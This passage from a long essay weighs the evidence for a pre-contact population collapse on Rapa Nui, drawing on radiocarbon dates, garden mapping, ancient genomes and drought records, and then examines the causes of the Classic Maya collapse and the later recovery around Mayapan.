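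DiNapoli and colleagues write that their results "falsify" the claim of a decline, which is too strong. In all four versions of their model, a population below K can shrink only if palm cover or climate pushes K down. None of the versions allows for a crash with another cause, such as a war. They also concede that the sample may be too small to tell the four versions apart. If the dates can't show whether clearing the forest helped or hurt, they are unlikely to reveal a moderate fall in population. Summed dates did not reproduce the known history of the Basin of Mexico, even though the crash there was far larger. The dates from Rapa Nui are compatible with steady growth, but probably also with several histories that include a decline.

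Other kinds of dates have the same limits. DiNapoli and colleagues cite Mulrooney, who simulated the dates that a collapse around 1680 would leave and found that dates from real settlements did not match. They also cite Stevenson and colleagues, who dated 428 pieces of obsidian by how much water their broken surfaces had absorbed and concluded that no island-wide collapse took place before contact. Lima and colleagues read the same obsidian record as showing that farming slowed in some places around 1400 and again after 1660. Both readings could be right if people left some districts and stayed in others.

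Scientific American's *Rethinking Easter Island's Historic 'Collapse'* describes an earlier study of radiocarbon dates from 11 statue platforms, in which DiNapoli's team found that construction also continued after 1722. Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who ran the statue-moving experiment, doubts that all of these dates belong to building work. She adds that Diamond described a series of damaging events, made worse by European contact, rather than a single crash. Lima and colleagues point out that the building curve has much the same shape as their own, with a peak around 1450 and a slowdown after 1550. In any case, building activity alone does not show whether the population fell, since a community can keep building after losing a third of its people or stop without losing anyone.

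### How many people the gardens could feed

If the island could never have fed 15,000 people, the population can't have fallen from 15,000. Much of the argument about food concerns rock gardens, where islanders grew sweet potatoes and other crops among stones laid on the ground or mixed into the top 20 to 25 centimetres of soil. The stones keep moisture in, break up the wind and even out the temperature, and freshly broken rock adds minerals to poor soil.

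An earlier satellite survey estimated that rock gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres. Puleston and colleagues used it to model the food supply and estimated a maximum population of about 3,500 if the soil supplied little nitrogen, or about 17,500 if it supplied plenty. A population of 17,500 would imply a huge fall before 1722.

Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, mapped the gardens again using short-wave infrared images. These show differences in moisture and minerals, so they distinguish gardens from natural rock better than ordinary satellite images do. The team trained a classifier on 40 gardens they had recorded on the ground and on examples of bare soil, bedrock, grass, trees and buildings. It classified about 82 percent of the test data correctly, and the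 team removed obvious mistakes by hand. The gardens they identified covered only 0.76 square kilometres.

They then calculated how many people the gardens could have fed on sweet potatoes alone, for two levels of soil nitrogen and three ways of resting the land. The highest of the six results is 3,901, and the average is about 2,000. Adding 50% for fish and other crops raises the average to about 3,000, which matches the early visitors' estimates.

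This match depends on an arithmetical error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population calculation uses 760. The smaller area is the one that the study reports elsewhere, since it describes the gardens as roughly a fifth of the lowest previous estimate. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* gives the area as 185 acres, which is about 75 hectares. With the study's own yields, 76 hectares would feed a tenth as many people:

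| How farmers used the land | Soil nitrogen | People fed, as published (760 ha) | People fed by 76 ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Low | 1,119 | 112 |
| Every year | High | 3,901 | 390 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | Low | 912 | 91 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | High | 3,066 | 307 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | Low | 716 | 72 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | High | 2,248 | 225 |

The average falls to about 200 people, or 300 with the allowance for fish and other crops. The Dutch found perhaps ten times that number. Either the islanders got most of their food from somewhere other than rock gardens, or the map misses most of the gardens.

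Critics had already said that the map leaves out known gardens on the slopes of a large volcano and that the study ignores other kinds of farming, according to Archaeology. Christopher Stevenson, who has studied the gardens for many years, thinks the study seriously underestimates both the gardens' extent and the number of people, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the town and modern farms, which have disturbed about 25 square kilometres, may have destroyed some gardens. They also note that the surviving gardens may not all have been in use at the same time, which would lower the estimate further.

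With the area corrected, the map sets no useful upper limit on the population. That leaves Puleston's two estimates, which differ by a factor of five, and the gardens alone are not enough to choose between them.

### What fifteen genomes can exclude

Ancient DNA provides a much better test of whether the population fell. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. Representatives of the Rapanui community voted in favour of the research. It also confirmed that the remains came from the island, which supports the effort to bring them home.

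The 15 people were born around 1800 on average, late enough for their genomes to carry traces of any crash in the 1600s. They were almost certainly born before the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s, and none had detectable European ancestry.

In a small population, certain genetic variants occur together more often than chance would predict. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used these associations to estimate the effective population size over the previous 100 generations. The estimate is lowest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 people were born, and then rises steadily, with no dip in the 1600s. The low point is consistent with a small group of founders. A later genetic study, described in Anthropology.net's *Polynesian Founder Effects* (2026), found that the bottlenecks in Hawaiʻi and Rapa Nui were stronger than those of the Finns or the Amish, two standard examples of populations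 with few founders.

More than one history can produce the same curve, so Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also ran simulations. Each simulated population went through a founding bottleneck and then grew. The researchers varied the date and size of a second fall, including no fall. They drew 15 genomes from each population, analysed them as they had the real ones, and compared the results. Falls that left between 10 and 50 percent of the population did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no second fall. A separate test, based on the total length of the matching stretches in each person's DNA, was less sensitive and ruled out only falls that left 20 percent or less.

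If about 3,000 people lived on the island in 1722, and more than half of the population had survived any earlier fall, the peak was below 6,000. That rules out the 15,000 of the ecocide account and Puleston's 17,500. It also conflicts with the Brander–Taylor simulation, in which the population drops from 10,000 to 3,800, although that decline takes centuries and the geneticists simulated a sudden one. The genetic evidence is the best available on the question. It is also independent of Hunt and Lipo, who co-wrote both the 2021 radiocarbon study and the garden study and had argued against ecocide for years.

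A milder fall remains possible. A drop from 4,300 people to 3,000, for example, would be a loss of 30 percent, well outside the range that the simulations excluded. Its genetic signal would also be faint. If we use head counts as a rough substitute for effective population sizes, the chance that two gene copies descend from the same copy one generation earlier would rise from 1 in 8,600 to 1 in 6,000, an increase of about 1 in 20,000. A fall from 15,000 to 1,500 would raise it by about 1 in 3,300, six times as much.

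A 30 percent loss would have been worse the faster it happened. Spread over the 120 years of the first decline that Lima and colleagues propose, it amounts to 0.3 percent a year, which quite possibly nobody would have noticed. If famine had caused it within two or three years, almost one person in three would have died.

The 50 percent limit is approximate because it applies to effective size. Simulated populations that grew by more than 0.3 percent a year after settlement also matched the real genomes poorly. At that rate, the island would have needed about 730 settlers in 1250 to reach 3,000 people by 1722, a large number to have arrived by canoe. The number of people therefore probably grew faster than the effective size, so halving one would not necessarily halve the other exactly.

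### The drought after 1550

The climate did change, probably by a lot. *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) reports hydrogen isotope measurements in leaf wax from two of the island's few freshwater sites, the Rano Aroi wetland and the crater lake of Rano Kao. At both sites, the wax became richer in heavy hydrogen in the mid-1500s, a sign of less rain. It stayed that way for as long as the records remain usable, which at Rano Kao is until about 1710.

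Stein and colleagues estimated the drop in rainfall using the relationship between rainfall and δD in modern rain. Each extra 100 millimetres of rain a year lowers the rain's δD by about 1.4 parts per thousand. At Rano Aroi, the wax implies that δD in rain was 10.4 parts per thousand higher between 1550 and 1720 than in the previous 350 years, which corresponds to a shortfall of about 750 millimetres a year. The figure for Rano Kao is about 620, and their overall estimate is 600 to 800. Rainfall between 2010 and 2017 was about 370 millimetres a year below that of the previous two decades, and that was enough to dry out Rano Raraku, the lake in the statue quarry.

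The start of the drought is more certain than its size. The two records agree on the timing, and no sediment from about 1550 to 1720 survives at Rano Raraku, which also suggests that the lake was dry. A change in plants could have caused the isotope shift, but Stein and colleagues found no sign of one in the mix of wax compounds at either site. However, annual rainfall accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation in the isotopes of modern rain, so isotopes give only a rough estimate of rainfall. The island now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year. A drop of 700 millimetres from that level would leave 400, so either the centuries before 1550 were much wetter than today or the estimate is too high.

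Water was scarce because it drains quickly through the island's fractured rock, and the islanders already had ways of coping. They collected rain in carved stone basins, built cisterns on the coast and had been covering fields with stones since about 1300. Stein and colleagues suggest that the drought first made people rely more on fresh groundwater seeping out along the shore. A 2019 survey found these seeps still flowing well after several dry years, because water takes 10 to 50 years to pass through the main aquifer. A drought of more than a century would outlast that reserve, and some of the seeps may have become too salty to drink.

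Rano Kao, by contrast, still held water. Between 1600 and 1650, people built many more stone houses on its rim, at Orongo, and the island's ritual centre moved there from Rano Raraku. Farmers abandoned some fields in the early 1600s, and platform building slowed. Chiefs had claimed political power by descent from the first settlers, but under the new system, *tangata manu*, men won it in a ritual athletic contest.

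If this is right, the islanders replaced their political order without a population collapse. But the link between the drought and these changes rests mostly on timing. In Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), Stein says the exact mechanism is still unclear, and that less rain could have worsened erosion, reduced drinking water or stunted plants. Leaf wax also doesn't measure population. Stein and colleagues write that the population was stable in these centuries, but they take this from earlier work, including the garden map and the genomes, so it should not count as another test.

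The timing of the drought fits poorly with Lima and colleagues' view that a drier climate caused the falls in their curve. The first and clearest decline ends in about 1550, just as the severe drought begins, and the curve then recovers during some of the driest decades. Rainfall at Rano Aroi had been decreasing slowly since about 1300, so climate may have played some part earlier, but the severe drought came too late to explain that decline.

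### The disaster of the 1860s

The island's worst population crash, which nobody disputes, began in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Other countries condemned the raids, but only a few captives came home. Smallpox then spread through the island, and the population fell to about 110. If some 3,000 people had lived there before the raids, fewer than 4 percent remained. Part of the decline was due to emigration, as several hundred people left for Mangareva and Tahiti in the early 1870s, but the total loss was still larger than the one in the ecocide account.

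The raids directly caused the smaller part of the decline. They removed a third of the 3,000 people, and nearly 95 percent of the remaining 2,000 then died or left. Small populations are vulnerable to sequences like this, in which one disaster exposes the survivors to the next.

The islanders did not cause this shock. *Rapa Nui's Ruin Wasn't 'Ecocide.' Stop Blaming The Victims* (Eyre, 2026), a commentary in Honolulu Civil Beat, argues that colonisers wiped out the population and then convinced the world that the islanders had done it to themselves. The events of the 1860s support the first claim. The second is less fair to the researchers who proposed ecocide, because the islanders and their rats did destroy the forest, and before the genomic evidence there was no strong evidence against a large earlier fall in population.

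A population of 110 takes about 330 years to grow back to 3,000 at 1 percent a year, 165 years at 2 percent and 110 years at 3 percent. Chile's 2017 census counted 7,750 residents, of whom about 3,500 identified as Rapanui. The island's Rapanui population therefore took roughly 140 years to return to its level at European contact, growing about 2.5 percent a year on average. Many of the 3,500 also have ancestors from elsewhere, and the count excludes Rapanui who live on the Chilean mainland.

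The Rapanui did not rebuild on their own. Chile annexed the island in 1888, and for half of the twentieth century much of it was a sheep ranch. Later growth depended on imported food and medicine, and on newcomers from the mainland. DiNapoli told Scientific American that the amount of surviving heritage in language, arts and customs is "quite notable and impressive". But nobody can now read rongorongo, the island's script, and the island is still governed as part of Chile.

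## The Maya lowlands: why the cities failed

Specialists disagree about whether the population of Rapa Nui fell before Europeans came, but the population of the southern Maya lowlands certainly fell. Between about 750 and 1000, kings there stopped putting up monuments, the cities emptied and forest grew over them. The Maya lowlands cover the Yucatán Peninsula and the forests at its base, in what are now southern Mexico, northern Guatemala and Belize. Millions of Maya live in the region today, but dozens of their kingdoms ended. Archaeologists still disagree about why.

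### The lowlands at their height

In 2025 the archaeologist Francisco Estrada-Belli and colleagues estimated that 9.5 to 16 million people lived in the central lowlands during the Late Classic period (600–900), according to Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows*. They used lidar, in which an aircraft fires laser pulses through gaps in the forest canopy to map the ground. The estimate implies an average of 100 to 168 people per square kilometre across the area's 95,000 square kilometres, countryside included. The population estimate is 45 percent higher than the team's 2018 figure.

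Lidar has greatly improved the count of buildings, but it can't show which houses stood empty in a given century, so estimating the population still takes some guesswork. *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes* (Kuil, Carr and colleagues, 2016) describes how the archaeologist Patrick Culbert estimated the population density of Tikal, one of the largest Maya cities. He assumed that people lived in half of the structures at any one time, with 5.6 people in each household, which gave about 500 people per square kilometre. If they lived in three quarters of the structures, the estimate would rise to about 750.

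The lidar survey also found that nearly every structure stood within five kilometres of a large or medium-sized plaza group, where elites lived and held ceremonies. Nearly all farmers therefore lived within reach of a court and would have been affected by its troubles.

The cities' weak point was their water supply. About 80 percent of the rain falls between May and October, it drains away through the limestone, and in the central lowlands the groundwater was mostly too deep for wells. Tikal stored its rain in a chain of reservoirs that ran down through the city, and farmers at Caracol, in Belize, built terraces that held soil and moisture on the slopes. Grain doesn't keep for years in this climate, so stored harvests could not feed a city for long.

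*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues, 2023) places the greatest population growth between 600 and 750 and the decline between 750 and 950, steepest before 850. By 835, more than 63 percent of the kingdoms that erected dated monuments had broken up. The last such monuments in the south date from the early 900s. A single city could fail within a few decades, fast enough to meet Tainter's definition of collapse, but the region as a whole took well over a century. Some small places, such as Barton Ramie in Belize, stayed populated throughout.

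### Thirteen years without a proper wet season

The most precise record of drought in these centuries comes from a stalagmite in Grutas Tzabnah, a shallow cave in north-western Yucatán. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) counted its yearly layers, each about a millimetre thick, and used uranium-thorium dating to place them on the calendar to within six years. They took about a dozen samples from each layer and measured the heavy isotope oxygen-18, which is scarcer in rain from a good wet season, so the lowest value in each layer shows how wet that year's wet season was. Earlier work on the cave had produced only about one value per year. James points out in the University of Cambridge's *Stalagmites in Mexican caves reveal duration and severity of drought* that crops depend on wet-season rain, and that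 an annual average can hide how much fell in that season.

James and colleagues defined an extreme drought as at least three consecutive years in which the wet season was drier than average by more than one standard deviation. They found eight between 871 and 1021. One began in 894 and lasted four years, and after a single wet year, five more dry years followed. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942. No drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted more than ten years.

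Droughts of this kind could kill many people. Estimates for the colonial period put the loss of Indigenous population in drought famines at 20 to 50 percent, with the worst losses after two droughts between 1648 and 1653. Scott Fedick and Louis Santiago, whose classification of droughts James and colleagues adopt, estimate that several failed wet seasons in a row would remove almost nine tenths of the region's edible plant species, and that maize, beans and squash would all fail.

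At Uxmal, 51 kilometres from the cave, the known inscriptions date only from 895 to 907, amid a cluster of droughts, and the city's political system seems to have ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. But Chichén Itzá, 94 kilometres from the cave, flourished into the late 900s. James told Eos, a science magazine, that the timing does not mean drought was the cause, or even the most important factor. The droughts may have led to famine, disease and violence, or these may have begun earlier and left people less able to cope.

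This record starts too late for the southern cities. Most of their kings had stopped putting up monuments a generation before 871, and the 13-year drought came about a century after most of the southern kingdoms had collapsed. The cave is also almost 400 kilometres north of Tikal. An older and coarser record from the same cave shows dry periods around 806, 829, 842 and 857, which overlap with the southern collapse, but it is hard to tell how unusual they were. The climate scientist Sophie Warken, who did not work on the new record, told Eos she would like it extended in both directions to check whether its droughts were exceptional for the region.

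### Less predictable rain

Another stalagmite, from Yok Balum Cave in southern Belize, grew near several southern cities, and its record covers the whole period of their decline. Braun and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 isotope measurements from it, spanning 1,600 years. The carbon isotopes point to a dry period between 600 and 800, and unusually dry or wet years were more frequent between 700 and 900.

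The more original part of the study is about whether farmers could have predicted the seasonal rain. Braun and colleagues compared the isotope pattern within each year to the patterns in other years. When similar patterns recur, last year's rain is a good guide to this year's, and their predictability index is high. Random seasons would produce an index of at most 1 in a stalagmite growing at the same rate. Between 800 and 1000 the index was below 1, so experience of past seasons would have been little help.

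Farmers cleared their fields, burned them at the end of the dry season and planted just before the rain. If the rain came weeks late, much of the seed was lost, even if the year's total rainfall was normal. People can adapt to a climate that is dry every year by changing their crops or planting dates, but no single planting date suits rain that comes in May one year and July the next. Unreliable rain would also have embarrassed the kings, who presented themselves as intermediaries with the rain gods.

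The timing fits less well than the study's title implies. In one passage, predictability declines from about 500, and in another it stays high until 750. The difference matters because the population around Uxbenká, a city less than three kilometres from the cave, began to fall around 680. The index reached its lowest point around 1000, long after the southern courts had gone. Another problem is that stalagmites grow slowly in dry years, so each year yields fewer samples and the seasons blur together. Braun and colleagues simulated this effect and concluded that it could explain only part of the decline. Their index is probably better evidence about why the old form of government didn't return than about why it fell.

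### Itzan, where the rain did not fail

The strongest evidence against drought as a general explanation comes from Itzan, a centre in the south-west of the lowlands. In *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied mud from the lake beside it. They used coprostanol, a molecule from human faeces, to estimate how many people lived nearby, and products of burning to track fire. They used carbon isotopes in leaf wax to estimate how much maize grew around the lake, and hydrogen isotopes to estimate rainfall.

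The population peaked around 850. Between about 810 and 950, coprostanol and traces of fire dropped abruptly and trees replaced maize, but the hydrogen isotopes show no shift towards drought. They vary by only 22 parts per thousand over the whole record, compared with 55 at Lake Salpetén, 95 kilometres to the north-east. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that the nearby mountains kept the rain steady by forcing moist air upwards.

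The samples are 50 to 100 years apart, so they could have missed a drought of a few years, and possibly even one of thirteen, but a dry period of several decades should have left some trace. Widespread maize farming could also have hidden a drought around 850, because maize makes the climate look wetter in leaf wax. As trees later returned, the wax should have made the climate look drier, but it still shows no drought.

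Coprostanol is an imperfect measure of population. Its level was lower in the Classic period than in some earlier centuries, although excavations show that more people lived there. Gwinneth and colleagues attribute this to better farming, which washed less soil into the lake. Reduced erosion could also explain some of the later drop in coprostanol, since returning forest holds soil in place. But excavations also show that the population fell, so only the size of its decline is uncertain.

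*The development and disintegration of a Classic Maya center* describes a similar case at Uxbenká, which slowly broke up and lost its people despite having excellent farmland and some of the highest rainfall in the Maya region. The city's climate did become drier, but even the drier years may have brought enough rain for maize.

Other local evidence supports drought as a cause. According to *Classic Maya landscape adaptation, agricultural productivity, and political dynamics* (2025), an increasingly variable climate between the ninth and eleventh centuries hurt rain-fed farming on the hillsides of the upper Belize River valley, and people moved away. Households on the damp soils beside the river seem to have thrived. The two groups lived close together and probably faced much the same wars and rulers, so the most obvious difference between them is access to water. Together with the evidence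 from Itzan, this suggests that drought drove people out of some places, while people left others for different reasons.

### How failure could spread

A city with enough rain could still fail because its neighbours did. In SciTechDaily's *Hidden Clues Challenge the Long-Held Theory Behind the Maya Civilization's Collapse*, Gwinneth argues that Itzan failed because trade, politics and migration connected Maya cities so closely that a crisis in one region spread to the others.

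Refugees are the simplest way for one city's failure to spread to another. Suppose two neighbouring cities have 10,000 people each and enough land to feed 12,000 each. A drought cuts the number the first city can feed to 6,000, and the other 4,000 people walk to the second. The second city now has 14,000 people and food for 12,000, although its own rainfall has not changed. Its people can share the shortage or fight to keep the newcomers out. If some of the newcomers move on, a third city has the same problem.

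Trade in food could spread a shortage only over a limited distance, because porters eat part of what they carry. Kuil and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the practical limit at around 150 kilometres. Itzan was close enough to the drier centre of the lowlands for grain to move between them as trade or tribute. The effects of war and politics could spread further. When a powerful dynasty fell, the lesser kings who depended on it lost an ally and a source of prestige goods, and their rivals had a reason to attack.

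All this is plausible, but the lake mud contains no direct evidence of it. It also conflicts with the view of some archaeologists that the collapse began in the south-west, around Itzan. If they are right, the trouble can't have spread there from cities that drought had already ruined. The wars that broke up the nearby Petexbatun kingdom would then be a more likely trigger, and drought would have made matters worse elsewhere later. Better dates could settle this, because cities in the dry areas should have failed first if failure spread from there.

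### War, kings and worn-out land

Inscriptions mention more wars between 700 and 800, before or at the start of the main decline. According to one theory, which Kuil and colleagues attribute to the archaeologist Douglas Kennett and others, a drought around 660 broke larger alliances into small rival states, whose wars then destroyed them between 800 and 900. The link from drought to war is the weak step in this theory. *Rainfall, temperature, and Classic Maya conflict* notes that some studies of climate and conflict find more fighting when rainfall varies, while others find less when water is short enough to hurt farming. Maya kings may also have had many reasons to fight that were unrelated to rainfall.

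Braun and colleagues partly blame the kings. They argue that rulers spent their wealth on relatives and ceremony, which left little room to adapt. The number of dated monuments rose between 700 and 800, and they interpret this as an attempt by kings with shrinking surpluses to shore up their authority. That is possible, but the population was also near its peak in these decades, and we'd expect more monuments if there were simply more courts with labour to spare. The monuments are evidence of what kings spent on, but not of whether another policy would have saved them.

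The evidence that farmers ruined the land is mixed. Some important tree species became scarce around Tikal. But at Itzan, burning was less common in the Classic period than a thousand years earlier, although more people lived there, and farmers seem to have found ways to grow food with less erosion. The terraces at Caracol also slowed erosion. Clearing forest may still have made droughts somewhat worse, because forests return water to the air. Gwinneth and colleagues cite a proposal that deforestation reduced rainfall in parts of the lowlands.

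A team that included Kennett and the archaeologist Claire Ebert used inscriptions, climate records and radiocarbon dates to combine several of these causes into one explanation. In the team's account, summarised in UC Santa Barbara's *Why Classic Maya cities rose and fell*, farmers normally do better if they live near their fields, and cities brought disease and inequality. People accepted these disadvantages when droughts and wars made it worth living near reservoirs, improved fields and a protector. They left when the land around the cities had deteriorated and better weather made the countryside livable again. Kennett was most surprised that people abandoned the cities while the climate was improving. In the University of Pittsburgh's *What really led to the decline of Maya kingdoms?* (2025), Ebert says the team found no simple relationship between rainfall and the success of cities.

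This agrees with the Yok Balum record, where the climate became wetter again during the decline but no more predictable, though the two studies are not independent, since Kennett worked on both. The size of the population loss is a bigger difficulty. People who move from a city to a nearby farm do not change the region's total, but the summed radiocarbon dates for the lowlands fall sharply, and much of the south then stayed thinly populated for centuries. Better weather in the countryside may well explain why people left the cities, but it can't explain why so few people remained in the countryside.

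### A model of reservoirs and drought

Kuil and colleagues built a model to test whether modest droughts could have emptied a city like Tikal. It simulates one square kilometre of farmland month by month, and rainfall is the only outside influence. Five quantities change: the water in the soil and reservoirs, the population, the capacity of the reservoirs, the community's vulnerability, and its "memory" of how full its stores have been.

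Rain adds water to the soil, and crops and wild plants use it. The soil's average water content sets the carrying capacity. Each person needs the crops grown with 0.6 millimetres of water a month, so an average of 102 millimetres in the soil can support 102/0.6 = 170 people. If the average drops to 80 millimetres, it can support only 133.

The model then compares the food that people grow with the food they need:

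F = food grown/food needed − 1

When F is positive, the population grows by up to 1.1 percent a year. When F is negative, births fall, deaths rise, and the population shrinks by up to 1.4 percent a year. So far nothing dramatic can happen. The collapse comes from vulnerability, which runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

dV/dt = −F(V − min[0, F])(1 − V).

V rises slowly while food is short and falls when there is a surplus. It multiplies the death rate by 1 + 4.5V¹⁵. Because the exponent is so high, V has little effect until it gets close to 1. The extra deaths are negligible at V = 0.5 and add about 16 percent at 0.8. At 0.9 the death rate nearly doubles, and at 1 it is five and a half times its usual level. A community can therefore get through several bad years with little sign of trouble and then lose people very quickly. In the model, "deaths" also include people who leave.

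People respond by building reservoirs:

dR/dt = 0.01 × N × M × V(1 − V) − 0.1R/N

The term V(1 − V) is largest when V is 0.5. Communities see no need to build reservoirs when they are comfortable and are unable to build them during a famine. A larger population has more labour to build reservoirs and keep them from silting up. When the reservoirs are partly empty, M falls and building slows, because a bigger reservoir is no use if it never fills.

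Kuil and colleagues started with 20 people per square kilometre in 487 and ran the model to the year 1000, once with reservoirs and once without. In the run with reservoirs, people begin building them after a drought around 665, and build many more from about 790, when the growing population runs short of food. The extra water lets the population grow past the size at which the other community stops growing. A dry period begins in 829 and the reservoirs empty. Both populations fall, and the one with reservoirs falls further. The community without reservoirs recovers almost to its earlier size, which makes it vulnerable again around 935. In the worst case the population drops by 80 percent.

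An invented example shows why storage can make the loss larger. Suppose a square kilometre feeds 170 people on rain alone and 220 with reservoirs. In a two-year drought the land feeds only 130, but the reservoirs cover the gap, so the community with reservoirs loses nobody while the one without has 40 people too many. If the drought lasts ten years and the reservoirs dry out, both communities can feed only 130. The community without reservoirs then has 40 people too many, or 24 percent, and the one with reservoirs has 90, or 41 percent. The same number can live through the long drought in both, but the reservoirs had allowed 50 more people to live there beforehand, and those people depended on water that ran out. In the full model the larger shortage also pushes V closer to 1, so the loss can overshoot.

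The Maya farmers in this model do not damage their environment, unlike the islanders in the Brander–Taylor model, who use up their forest. They build each reservoir as a sensible response to the last drought.

The 80 percent figure depends on uncertain assumptions. Starting with 80 people per square kilometre instead of 20 moves the collapse 50 years earlier or 60 to 100 years later. The crop's sensitivity to drought is just as important. At the standard setting for maize, a 20 percent water shortage reduces the harvest by 25 percent, compared with 22 percent in an alternative run. Kuil and colleagues conclude that population density and this sensitivity may matter as much as the drought. What people chose to grow could therefore have made a difference. *Profiling the diets of Classic Maya communities living in Southeastern Petén* reports signs that people in that area relied on maize as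 much as ever, or more, while many other communities were varying their diets. The apparent increase in maize reliance was not statistically significant.

Kuil and colleagues also borrowed the model's rainfall from the older stalagmite record at Grutas Tzabnah, multiplying it by 1.6 to match the average at Tikal. This assumes the south was dry whenever the north was, which evidence from Itzan gives us reason to doubt. They also adjusted the building and decay rates to match the dates of Tikal's real reservoirs, so the model's match with those dates isn't evidence that it is right. The model leaves out war and trade, and its population never gets as dense as Tikal's did or stays as low afterwards. It shows that moderate droughts could have caused an enormous loss in a crowded city that relied on stored water, but not that they did.

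### How much the Maya did to themselves

The Maya created the conditions that made drought so dangerous, though they did not cause the droughts themselves, except for a small part that may have come from clearing forest. Dry periods around 510, 545 and 665, when there were fewer people to feed, had not emptied the lowlands. The later droughts came closer together and may have been worse, which could explain some of the difference, but by then the region had over a hundred people per square kilometre and much less to fall back on.

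It is hard to call that growth a mistake, because nobody decided on it, and a ruler who refused to build a reservoir for fear of the city growing too large would have let people go thirsty in the next ordinary drought. As with the rats on Rapa Nui, the harm built up over generations, and those who started it could hardly have foreseen it. Kings, however, chose to fight their wars and could see the results.

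The Maya lowlands held dozens of states, so saying that "the Maya" destroyed themselves lumps attackers together with their victims. An attack by one state was an outside shock to the town that suffered it. If refugees and wars brought down Itzan, its farmers had done little to cause their own ruin.

The evidence for a self-inflicted shock is strongest for the political collapse. Wars increased before most of the kingdoms fell, and at least one area lost its rulers and its people with no sign of a long drought. The cause of the population loss is less clear. Drought famines in colonial Yucatán reduced the population by up to half, though under a different government and with new diseases present, so drought could have caused much of the loss in the drier parts of the lowlands. To tell whether drought did more damage than war and overcrowding, researchers would need to compare the order in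 which the southern cities failed with climate records, which are still too few and too coarse there to match to individual cities. The narrow ecocide account, in which farmers wore out their land and starved, has the least support of all the explanations.

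## The Maya lowlands: what recovered and what did not

When the southern cities failed, their people lost their kings, but Maya states in the drier north of the Yucatán Peninsula lasted longer, and new states replaced them when they fell. In the central and southern lowlands, the rain and the forest came back, but most of the people never did. One region therefore recovered fairly quickly, while another within a few hundred kilometres hardly recovered at all.

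### Where the survivors went

In at least some places, people had time to leave. La Joyanca, a smaller centre in northern Guatemala, lost its population gradually between 850 and 1050, according to the archaeologist Charlotte Arnauld and colleagues. If the density of the central lowlands fell from 100 people per square kilometre to 5 between 850 and 1200, the average loss was about 0.9 percent a year. Emigration, smaller families and a somewhat higher death rate could together produce that average, although losses were surely much worse in some years.

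Many of those who stayed in the south lived beside permanent water. Small communities survived around the lakes of the central Petén, the forested north of Guatemala. At Laguna Las Pozas, near the Pasión River, farmers cleared forest between 900 and 1200 while trees grew back on abandoned land next to them.

*Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* (Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues, 2026) describes a wetland village in north-western Belize that people used into the 1300s. It lies within a kilometre of uplands that had emptied centuries earlier. The villagers farmed beside canals, close to a year-round water table. They fished with weighted nets, ate river snails and owned blades of imported obsidian.

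In Brown (2026), *Ancient Maya wetlands reveal settlement that thrived amid collapse*, Beach calls the site a likely refuge from drought and political unrest. "Refuge" describes it better than "persistence". The surrounding fields had been in use for about a thousand years, but the village's wooden posts date from around the year 1000 or later, when the uplands had already lost most of their people. Some older pottery suggests earlier visits or a smaller settlement, but the excavated buildings belong to people who moved in or rebuilt after the collapse.

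Other survivors probably went north, where several towns grew in the ninth and tenth centuries. *Reconsidering the Terminal Classic in the Northern Lowlands* (Shaw 2024) suggests that large numbers of southerners strained a drier region that was also having droughts. The Cochuah region's population peaked in this period, then declined too. *The Late Terminal Classic in the Cochuah Region* (Shaw 2023) found that the people who remained took pots and stone tools from abandoned buildings and sometimes went short of food. They still laid plaster floors and buried their dead in the traditional way.

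### From Chichén Itzá to Mayapan

Chichén Itzá, the leading northern city, lost its power between 1000 and 1100, a century of severe drought. The north had a regional capital again within roughly a century. This was Mayapan, about 100 kilometres away, which existed by about 1150 and was growing fast by 1200. At its height it had 15,000 to 20,000 residents and a defensive wall nine kilometres long. Noble families, including the Xiu and the Cocom, governed it through a council, and some of these families had helped to overthrow the rulers of Chichén Itzá.

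Masson, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Postclassic Maya population recovery and rural resilience in the aftermath of collapse*, studied how ordinary people around Mayapan lived before and after the northern cities fell. (The Postclassic runs from about 1000 to the Spanish conquest.) The team mapped 15 square miles around Mayapan with lidar, then walked about 30 percent of the area looking for pottery that would date the houses (Learn 2024, *Why the idea that the Maya civilization 'collapsed' is wrong*). The countryside was already well populated before the northern cities fell, people went on living there after the cities' rulers had gone, and after the twelfth century settlements were everywhere.

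Masson and colleagues conclude that villages made the political recovery possible by taking in people who left the cities and preserving knowledge that the next state needed. Masson suggests that administrators moved to the countryside when a city fell, and that they or their descendants later helped set up its successor. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since potsherds can show that a family lived in a house but not whether anyone in it knew how to collect tribute or run a court.

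The survey also covers a very small part of the northern plains' roughly 52,000 square kilometres. We would expect the area around Mayapan to have recovered unusually well, because a capital later grew there. For the north as a whole, Masson and colleagues call the population's recovery "substantial (if partial)".

Geography helped the northern plains, where groundwater usually lies less than ten metres down and people could reach it through caves and natural sinkholes. In the central lowlands it is often more than a hundred metres down. A northern village could therefore still get drinking water after losing its rulers, but Tikal relied on reservoirs, and somebody had to organise their upkeep.

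### How Mayapan broke up

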